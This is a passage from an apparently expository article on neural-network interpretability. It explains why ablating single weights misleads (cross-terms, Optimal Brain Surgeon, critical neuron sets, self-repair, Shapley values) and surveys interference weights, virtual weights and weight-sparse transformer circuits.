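where c is the cross-term, which measures how much a change to one weight alters the effect of changing the other. Zeroing a weight means a change of −1. Zeroing either weight alone therefore costs 0.5 whatever c is, while zeroing both costs 1 + c. That is 1.9 if c = 0.9, but only 0.1 if c = −0.9.

A cross-term can come from the data. If the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the loss is half the squared error, c is the average of x₁ × x₂. When c is 0.9, the two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, so the two weights contribute almost the same signal. When c is −0.9, the inputs nearly always have opposite signs and the two contributions mostly cancel. Removing both contributions then changes the output little, but removing only one leaves the other uncancelled.

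So the same ablation result, 0.5, describes a weight that works with its neighbour and a weight that mostly works against it.

### Letting the other weights readjust

*Optimal Brain Damage* ignores cross-terms when it ranks weights for deletion. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes them. As *Second order derivatives for network pruning* describes it, the method deletes one weight and moves all the others to the values that keep the loss lowest. The cost of losing weight q is then

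w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

H is the Hessian, the matrix with each weight's curvature on the diagonal and the cross-terms off it. [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry for weight q in the inverse of H. In the two-weight example, that entry is 1/(1 − c²), or about 5.26, so the increase in loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.095.

The result is the same for both signs of c, but the remaining weight moves in opposite directions:

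| | c = 0.9 | c = −0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of zeroing one weight, other fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of zeroing one weight, other readjusted | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Value of the other weight after readjustment | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Cost of zeroing both | 1.9 | 0.1 |

With c = 0.9, the remaining weight nearly doubles to compensate for the removed one. With c = −0.9, it shrinks almost to zero because it has little left to cancel. If c were exactly 1, only the sum of the two weights would matter, so readjusting one would fully compensate for removing the other.

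Removing a weight while keeping the others fixed measures how much the trained network depends on it. Letting the other weights readjust after the removal tests whether a slightly different network could perform well without it, which is what someone compressing a model wants to know. A trained network can depend on a weight even when the others could easily readjust to replace it.

Hassibi and Stork found large cross-terms in every problem they studied. In one test, they trained a nine-weight network on XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete, and neither chose the smallest. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after deleting either the smallest weight or the one Optimal Brain Damage chose. Optimal Brain Surgeon readjusted the remaining eight weights and reached zero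 error without retraining. The simpler methods sometimes chose correctly from other starting points, and XOR is a tiny problem. But Optimal Brain Surgeon also matched the accuracy of earlier networks on three small benchmarks, using 14 weights instead of 58, 15 instead of 39, and 4 instead of 39.

The full calculation does not scale to language models. For seven billion weights, the Hessian has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries.

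### Four neurons that fail together

Language models contain a much more extreme version of the a + b ≥ 1 example. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for small sets of neurons whose joint removal wrecks the model. They ranked neurons by how much noise in the input changed their activations, then set the activations of the top-ranked neurons to zero, expanding the set one neuron at a time until perplexity jumped.

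In two Llama models they found sets of four, and tested every combination:

| Neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Qin and colleagues put the damage at up to five to six orders of magnitude, but their own figures are slightly lower, an 88,000-fold increase for the smaller model and 29,000-fold for the larger. They also call the effect of removing fewer than four neurons mild, although removing the worst set of three more than doubled the larger model's perplexity.

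The combined effect is still far larger than the sum of the separate effects. In the smaller model, removing the four neurons separately raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.03 nats each, or 0.09 nats in total. Removing them together raises it by 11.4 nats, about 125 times as much. In the larger model, removing one of the four on its own slightly improves perplexity, but removing it after the other three raises perplexity from 18.6 to 386,563.

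Qin and colleagues identified critical neurons rather than individual weights, and most of those neurons are in down projections, where each output is a sum over thousands of weights. Their result still matters for the search for super weights. Subramanian and colleagues had taken the harmless removal of two large weights as a sign that Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B have no super weights. But the instruction-tuned versions of both models have small sets of neurons that prove critical only when the whole set is removed. If a set of weights behaves the same way, a search that removes one or two candidates at a time could miss it.

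### Self-repair

Later layers can also offset a loss within a single run, even though no other weight changes, because their activations depend on what earlier layers add to the residual stream.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next token. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, let the later layers respond, and recorded how far the score fell. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it, which would make the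 total effect at least as large.

The later layers explain the gap. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the token's score than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout cannot be necessary for this effect, because the model was trained without it. It had been proposed as an explanation because it switches units off at random during training, which favors networks that still work without them.

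Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing in several model families, using ordinary text and smaller ablations. They removed single attention heads, which run in parallel within an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

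Part of this repair is just arithmetic in the final normalisation layer. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head lowers the score to 14.5 but also slightly shortens the residual stream's vector. If the layer therefore divides by a number 2% smaller, the score becomes 14.5 / 0.98 ≈ 14.8, a fall of about 0.2 instead of 0.5. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most.

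Researchers have measured how normalisation hides part of the effect of removing an attention head, and the arithmetic suggests that the same should apply to weights. If the removed contribution were a hundred times smaller and pointed in the same direction, the change in the vector's length would also be about a hundred times smaller, so normalisation would still hide about the same fraction of the effect.

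Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for 10% or more of a removed head's direct effect. The neurons that did so varied between prompts.

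More recent work suggests that such counteraction is routine in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, so on average each layer partly cancelled the previous layer's output. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This pattern cannot fully explain self-repair, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, which does not show the pattern.

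None of these studies zeroed single weights, but they affect how to interpret an ablation of one, because the change in loss always includes the response of the later layers. This change correctly measures what happens when the weight is missing, but it can understate what the weight contributed while it was there. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important when later layers fully compensate for its removal, a question that the ablation alone cannot answer.

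### Testing one factor at a time

Researchers who build climate or economic models face a related problem. Their models have many uncertain inputs, and sensitivity analysis is the study of which ones drive the uncertainty in the result. The most common approach is to vary one input while holding the rest at their default values. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric proof that this approach is inefficient, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats the argument.

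If all possible input values form a cube with the defaults at its centre, changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every tested point lies within the ball that just touches the faces. This ball fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, so with ten inputs, one-at-a-time changes leave more than 99.75% of the space unexplored.

Ablation either leaves a weight at its trained value or sets it to zero, so n weights have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Single-weight ablations test only n of these, plus the trained network itself. For Qin and colleagues' four neurons, ablating one at a time covers 5 of the 16 combinations, including the trained network, and the collapse happens when all four are ablated.

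The criticism only partly applies to neural networks. A climate modeller has to consider the whole cube because the true inputs are unknown, but anyone with a copy of a trained network knows its weights exactly. Most of the other corners are broken networks. One-at-a-time testing also has an advantage, which Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge. If only one thing has changed, any difference in the output must come from it. They object to treating the results as a full account of a nonlinear model.

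### Sobol indices and Shapley values

Sobol indices measure an input's influence while the other inputs vary too. The first-order index is

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y),

where V is the variance and E(y | x_i) is the average output for a given value of input i. It gives the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed that input. The total-order index also counts every interaction that involves the input. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone fixed all the other inputs.

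The earlier unit works when a + b ≥ 1. If each weight has an even chance of being 1 or 0, the unit works in three cases out of four. The first-order index is ⅓ for each weight, and the interaction between them accounts for the remaining third of the variance, so each total-order index is ⅔. One-at-a-time ablation gives both weights a score of zero.

These numbers depend on how often each weight is missing. If each has only a 1% chance of being zero, the first-order indices fall to about 0.01 and the total-order indices rise to about 0.99, because the unit fails only when both weights are zero. For uncertain inputs, we may be able to base a reasonable distribution on data, but there is no obvious distribution to choose for the weights of a finished network.

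Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the units of a network. A unit's Shapley value is the extra damage caused by removing it, averaged over every possible order of removing the units one by one. The values always add up to the damage from removing all the units.

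In the two-weight example with c = 0.9, removing a weight raises the loss by 0.5 if it goes first and 1.4 if it goes second, so each weight has a Shapley value of 0.95. With c = −0.9, the changes are 0.5 and −0.4, and the value is 0.05. Shapley values therefore distinguish two cases that single ablation cannot. For the smaller Llama model, Qin and colleagues' perplexities give each of the four neurons a Shapley value between 2.8 and 2.9 nats. That is a fairer measure of importance than the 0.01 to 0.03 nats from single ablation, but it doesn't show that nearly all the damage comes with the last removal.

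Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values cut accuracy on school maths problems by 14%, and removing just one of the highest-valued experts cut it by about as much. In a small digit classifier, they also compared neurons' Shapley values with the average size of the weights going into and out of them. With about 50 neurons and no penalty on large weights, the two measures were almost uncorrelated, but adding the penalty made the correlation high.

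Neither remedy is practical for individual weights. Even 256 experts have about 10⁷⁷ combinations, so any estimate has to rely on a sample. For seven billion weights, the number of combinations has about two billion digits. Testing only the pairs, at a million per second, would take more than 700,000 years.

Estimating Shapley values by sampling would not work here, because the values would be too small to measure. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and every weight set to zero would give each token the same probability, for a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. If the trained model has a loss of 2 nats, the Shapley values of all its weights add up to 8.8 nats. Divided among seven billion weights, that is an average of about 10⁻⁹ nats each, far below the level at which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could tell an effect from numerical noise. Most of the sampled networks would also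 be missing a large share of their weights at random, and we can learn little about what a weight does in a working network from its effect in one so badly damaged.

### A microprocessor, one transistor at a time

Konrad Kording, one of Dixit's co-authors, had earlier tested single lesions on a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled the 3,510 transistors in a simulation of the Atari games console's chip one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

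Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist interpreting these results as if they came from a brain might conclude that some of the 385 are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, and none is specific to any game. A transistor that is necessary for only one of the three games may well be necessary for a fourth.

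Jonas and Kording aimed their critique mainly at neuroscience, and they concede that brains have much more redundancy than chips. Language models do too. About 44% of the chip's transistors were indispensable for every game, whereas zeroing almost any single weight in a language model has almost no effect. The chip therefore illustrates a problem that would remain even if the effects of separate ablations did add up. Knowing exactly which transistors mattered for which games did not tell Jonas and Kording what any transistor did.

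The 1,565 harmless lesions are also ambiguous, because some of those transistors may play no part in starting the games, while others may have a substitute. Telling them apart would require disabling transistors in combination, and 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs.

Jonas and Kording think single lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as the same sum. Someone studying a language model can get closer to this by choosing the text. But even predicting "cold" after "Summer is hot. Winter is" requires grammar, word meanings and the contrast between the two sentences, so a weight that matters for this prediction could be involved in any of them.

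## Reading the weights between interpretable features

Researchers can work out what the units at the two ends of a weight represent and then read the weight itself, rather than changing it and watching the output. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program, which can't be followed without first working out what each stored value stands for. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) likewise proposes understanding all the neurons in a network first, then the weights that connect them.

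### Weights in an image classifier

The best-known successes come from work on InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021. In the curve detectors described in *Zoom In*, each strongly positive weight means that a piece of curve excites the larger detector. *Zoom In* also reports negative weights from earlier detectors of the opposite orientation, which inhibit the larger detector all along the curve. When an earlier detector's orientation differs slightly from the larger detector's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that the earlier detector fits better. Further up the network, one group of neurons responds to dog heads facing left and another to dog heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

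The researchers also tested their reading of the curve detectors by setting all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the trained detectors. This match is better evidence than a plausible description, because a badly mistaken reading would probably have produced a circuit that detects something else. But the trained detectors also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not know.

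The curve detectors, the standard example of readable weights, also show individual weights only indirectly. The 25 numbers that trace the shape of a curve are products of trained weights and aren't stored in the network. Olah and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the weights on either side of a narrow layer between the two neurons, ignoring a ReLU in between.

### Connections across several layers

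Voss and colleagues call such products expanded weights. They represent each neuron by a feature visualisation, an image optimised to activate it, and draw the weights between two neurons as a small grid beside the images. For neurons several layers apart, they replace each nonlinearity with a linear approximation and multiply the matrices in between. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, takes its strongest inputs from neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

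Leaving out the nonlinearities can also give the wrong answer. Suppose h and l are the amounts of fine and coarse detail in one part of an image. One neuron computes ReLU(h − l), another computes ReLU(l − h), and a third adds their outputs. Raising h from 1 to 2 raises the third neuron's output by 1 if l is 0 and lowers it by 1 if l is 3. But the expanded weight from h to the third neuron is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that h has no influence. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse detail in either direction.

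Researchers reading the weights between interpretable features usually looked only at the largest ones, since a neuron has too many small weights to inspect. They did not know how much the small weights contribute to the computation.

This work comes from an earlier stage of the field. Much of the later research is on language models, where every connection between layers passes through the residual stream.

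### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights for this case. They are the entries of W_inW_out, the product of a later layer's reading matrix and an earlier layer's writing matrix. For a single pair of features,

virtual weight from a to b = r_1w_1 + r_2w_2 + … ,

where w is the vector that a writes to the stream, r is the vector that b uses to read from it, and the sum runs over the stream's dimensions.

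The simplest virtual weights link the current token directly to the scores of possible next tokens. In a transformer with no layers, these weights are the whole model, and at best they approximate how often one token follows another. In larger models, they often represent pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the token "Barack" writes (2, 1, 0). If the model reads the score for "Obama" with the vector (2, 1, 0), the virtual weight is 5. If it reads the score for "spoon" with (1, 0, 2), the virtual weight is 2, so "Barack" also makes "spoon" more likely. Training could remove this effect by changing one of the vectors, but each vector also determines its token's connections to every other token.

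### Interference weights

A model with 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million such pairs. If its stream has 256 dimensions, only about 2.1 million trained numbers determine the virtual weights for all these pairs, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately. Some virtual weights exist only because features share dimensions, and researchers call these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

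In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Olah worked out how far one connection spills over into another. Suppose a network needs a connection of strength 1 from feature a to feature b, and all directions have length 1. The matrix that provides it also connects any other pair, a′ and b′, with strength

(a · a′) × (b · b′),

the product of the overlaps at the two ends. If both overlaps are 0.3, the unwanted connection has a strength of 0.09. If the two connections share an endpoint, one overlap is 1 and the strength is 0.3. The spillover can also help, when it happens to strengthen a connection that the network needs.

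Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked for these connections in a network where the right answer was known. The network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The entries of WᵀW are its virtual weights. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so at most 100 of the 10,000 entries should matter. They trained a second network from a different random start and found that those weights were clearly positive in both networks. The remaining entries, the interference weights, were unrelated between the two networks.

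In that network, someone could pick out most of the real weights by their size. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated function to compute, real weights and interference weights were similar in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly had to search for a setup with this overlap, and it did not last when they trained the network to convergence. They present the note as preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

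According to the note, a trained weight also may not always be the sum of the connections it carries. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, and the network has to double both. Adding the two connections gives a weight of 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4. But a weight of 2 already doubles both features, so the connections share that weight instead of each adding to it.

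### A language model written out in full

Turner and colleagues then looked for interference weights in a tiny transformer trained on ordinary text and code. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, four attention heads and about 2.9 million weights. It has no normalisation layers, so the products of its matrices are fixed. Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using 4,096 sparse features.

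Writing out every connection gives about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original number. The model has 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), and the last three families have a separate set of weights for each attention head.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
| --- | --- |
| Input to next-token scores | 21.0 million |
| Input to MLP features | 21.0 million |
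| MLP features to next-token scores | 16.8 million |
| Input, moved by attention, to next-token scores | 83.9 million |
| Input, moved by attention, to MLP features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention strength | 104.9 million |

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in some titles of academic papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three paths to the output, the direct path adds most to the score of "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

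The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" itself leads to "utions". This token never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. They estimate the KL divergence from removing the weight, using Fisher information:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a).

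Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability p. Adding the same amount to every score gives a variance of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight w that affects only the score of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p_j(1 − p_j),

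where s is the activation at the sending end. For a weight from a token, s is 1 when that token is the current one and 0 otherwise.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is missing. For the same kind of weight it has an exact formula:

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × c].

The number c is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A positive result means the weight helps.

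Two invented weights show how far these measures can depart from size. The values are averages over the places where the sending token occurs.

| | Large weight | Small weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 4 | 1 |
| Predicted probability of the token it promotes | 0.000001 | 0.3 |
| How often that token is correct | Never | 30% of the time |
| Effectiveness (nats) | 0.000008 | 0.105 |
| Helpfulness (nats) | −0.000001 | 0.090 |

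The larger weight has almost no effect because the token it promotes remains extremely unlikely.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" resembles the first column. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Since "utions" is never correct where "IN" occurs, c is always 0, and for a positive weight the logarithm is always negative. Removing the weight would therefore slightly lower the loss every time "IN" occurs in the training data. The formula also suggests why training leaves such a weight in place. When a token is wrong, the slope of the loss with respect to its score equals its predicted probability. Once the other paths have made "utions" very unlikely, that slope is close to zero, so gradient descent does almost nothing to correct the weight.

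### Size as a guide

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first, "E" second, and the other top entries are also capital letters that could plausibly continue a word. The weights are hard to tell apart by size because the median is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the largest.

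Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights help. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights promote Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

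Even the sign of a virtual weight can be hard to interpret on its own. One feature activates strongly only at the ends of lines in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The large positive weights are therefore not good evidence that the feature counts tokens. The weight from the newline token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other kinds of whitespace.

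Turner and colleagues explain this by tracing all the feature's inputs. Attention supplies a signal that the text is code at both newlines and other whitespace. The negative direct weights then keep the feature off at the other whitespace. This suppression is the main reason the feature detects newlines, and nobody could learn this from the newline weight alone.

The researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the whole model, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Of those in the middle, some were helpful and some harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

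### How many weights remain

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could delete them and read what was left. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the least effective upwards and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

These increases in loss are small compared with the improvement from training. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats and the trained model has a loss of 3.38, so removing 70% of the virtual weights undoes about 0.2% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every stage. But the remaining 30% is still about 99 million weights. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many as the original model has, badly hurt performance.

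They also measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% of them helped. Noise could account for most of that figure, because about 13% of the weights had no effect and random noise would make about half of the others look helpful. However, tens of percent still helped when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which leaves tens of millions of the model's 331 million virtual weights to explain.

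The description looks much sparser if small benefits don't count. About 2.4% of the sampled weights supplied 90% of the total helpfulness, which would correspond to around 8 million weights in the full model. Reaching 99% took 13.6%, or about 45 million. Both estimates add up separate effects, so they could be wrong if the weights interact strongly. Using the estimates would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of compute even for this model.

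### Limits of the study

The results come from one very small model whose training loss was still falling. The overlap between real and interference weights in the 2025 toy network also depended on incomplete training, so longer training might change how common large interference weights are. There is some evidence of interference weights in a larger model too. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. These connections have no effect on that text, but the earlier work did not measure their effect on the loss.

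Some of the apparent density may come from poorly chosen features. Several transcoder features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. The transcoder also does not reproduce the MLP exactly, so the researchers added the missing part of the MLP's output back as a correction, which they did not score. The example of "IN" and "utions" avoids these problems because both ends are tokens and the connection does not pass through the transcoder. It shows that interference can make a weight misleading even when it is clear what the weight connects.

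Virtual weights also cannot be edited one at a time in the original network. Removing the link from "IN" to "utions" would mean changing either the vector that "IN" writes or the vector that reads the score for "utions", and either change would alter many other connections. Turner and colleagues could remove a single virtual weight only because they had written out all the connections separately. Their measurements describe connections between features, not the 2.9 million numbers that training adjusted.

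They suspect that the problem is the basis, and that no other way of scoring the weights would make this description much sparser. If the tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, for example, a single rule linking tokens that end words to tokens that begin them might replace many separate weights. They also propose that in a better basis, almost all the weights should be ineffective or harmful, leaving a small helpful set to read. They did not find such a basis for their model, so its existence remains a conjecture.

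## When a single weight can be described

Turner and colleagues looked for a better basis after training. Another approach is to train the network to have few connections, so that its own units make a good basis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, which makes the transformers "weight-sparse".

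### Training with few connections

Each training step updates the weights as usual, then keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights kept usually falls over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

Limiting a network to few connections should make each one easier to interpret, because spreading a concept out uses up weights. If a concept occupies ten dimensions of the residual stream and five neurons need it, reading it takes 50 weights. If it occupies a single dimension, reading it takes five, which leaves 45 for use elsewhere. The limit also discourages using more neurons for a concept than it needs.

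The limit on nonzero weights also restricts which axes the residual stream can have. Rotating the residual stream of an ordinary transformer gives an equally valid set of weights, but doing the same to a weight-sparse transformer would usually fill its matrices with nonzero entries, which the training method doesn't allow.

One part of the model stays dense, a table Gao and colleagues added with an entry for every pair of the model's 2,048 tokens (about 4.2 million entries). Each entry raises or lowers the score of one possible next token after one current token, so each of these weights can be described exactly, by design. Unlike the virtual weights between tokens in Turner and colleagues' model, the entries don't interfere with one another, because training can set each one separately.

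The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. That seems too strong for the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts, especially in harder tasks, were still spread across several units that also had other functions. A weight into such a unit still takes part in more than one connection.

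### A circuit with nine weights

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. To find the part of a model that chooses the correct closing quote, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node stayed fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. They found a circuit with 12 nodes and nine weights.

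In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal there makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative signal a closing single quote. We can therefore describe the weight that carries the second signal into the attention head as passing on the type of quote.

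This circuit uses nine of the 41 weights that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Some, but not all, of the nodes have the same meaning across all the training text.

A second circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list.

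They correctly predicted new mistakes, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit. But they studied only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple. Across 20 tasks, an automatic search found circuits about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text.

### The cost of sparsity

In a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they move and multiply whole blocks of numbers, and when the nonzero weights are scattered, those blocks are mostly zeros.

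Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reports this limit. They think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This suggests that the two models represent quote type in corresponding ways, though the researchers call the results preliminary.

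### Readable circuits that may be wrong

A search for a small circuit can also produce one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and repeated the search. The circuits were usually smaller than those in a dense model and looked readable, but they often didn't match what the full models were doing.

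One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but a faithful method should not find a small circuit for a task that the model never learned.

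Parts of the network also behaved differently inside the circuits. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit, where it still worked because the search had kept only channels that respond to names. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. A description of that node, or of the weights attached to it, based on the circuit alone would be wrong for the full model.

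The clearest failure came from sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori's search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed this wrong rule. On sentences with two people of the same gender, they gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

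Normalisation explains part of the problem, as it does with self-repair. Removing most units shrinks the residual stream so much that a few nodes, amplified by normalisation, can have the effect of many. When Drori kept the normalisation scales at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Keeping the scales fixed improved the results on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in another.

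Drori made an important change to Gao and colleagues' method by setting removed units to zero instead of their average activations, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. A researcher commenting on Drori's post reports generally finding that averages give smaller circuits than zeros, but calls the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

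Another comment suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary looks for the combination of units outside the circuit whose removal does the most damage, rather than removing all of them. A circuit that works only because the removed parts happen to cancel would fail this test. The adversary needs some limits, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. They had also found that removing the circuits' nodes from the otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance. This shows that the nodes are necessary, but not that they do the same job in the circuit as in the full model. The bracket predictions are stronger evidence because they concern the full model's behaviour on new inputs, where many of Drori's circuits failed. Drori says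 his results count against the search method, not against training with sparse weights.

### Deleting weights after training

Training a network with few weights takes a lot of compute, so deleting weights from an ordinary trained network would be a convenient alternative if it worked as well. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on vision transformers, which classify images, by removing 70% or 90% of the weights and then training the networks further to recover accuracy.

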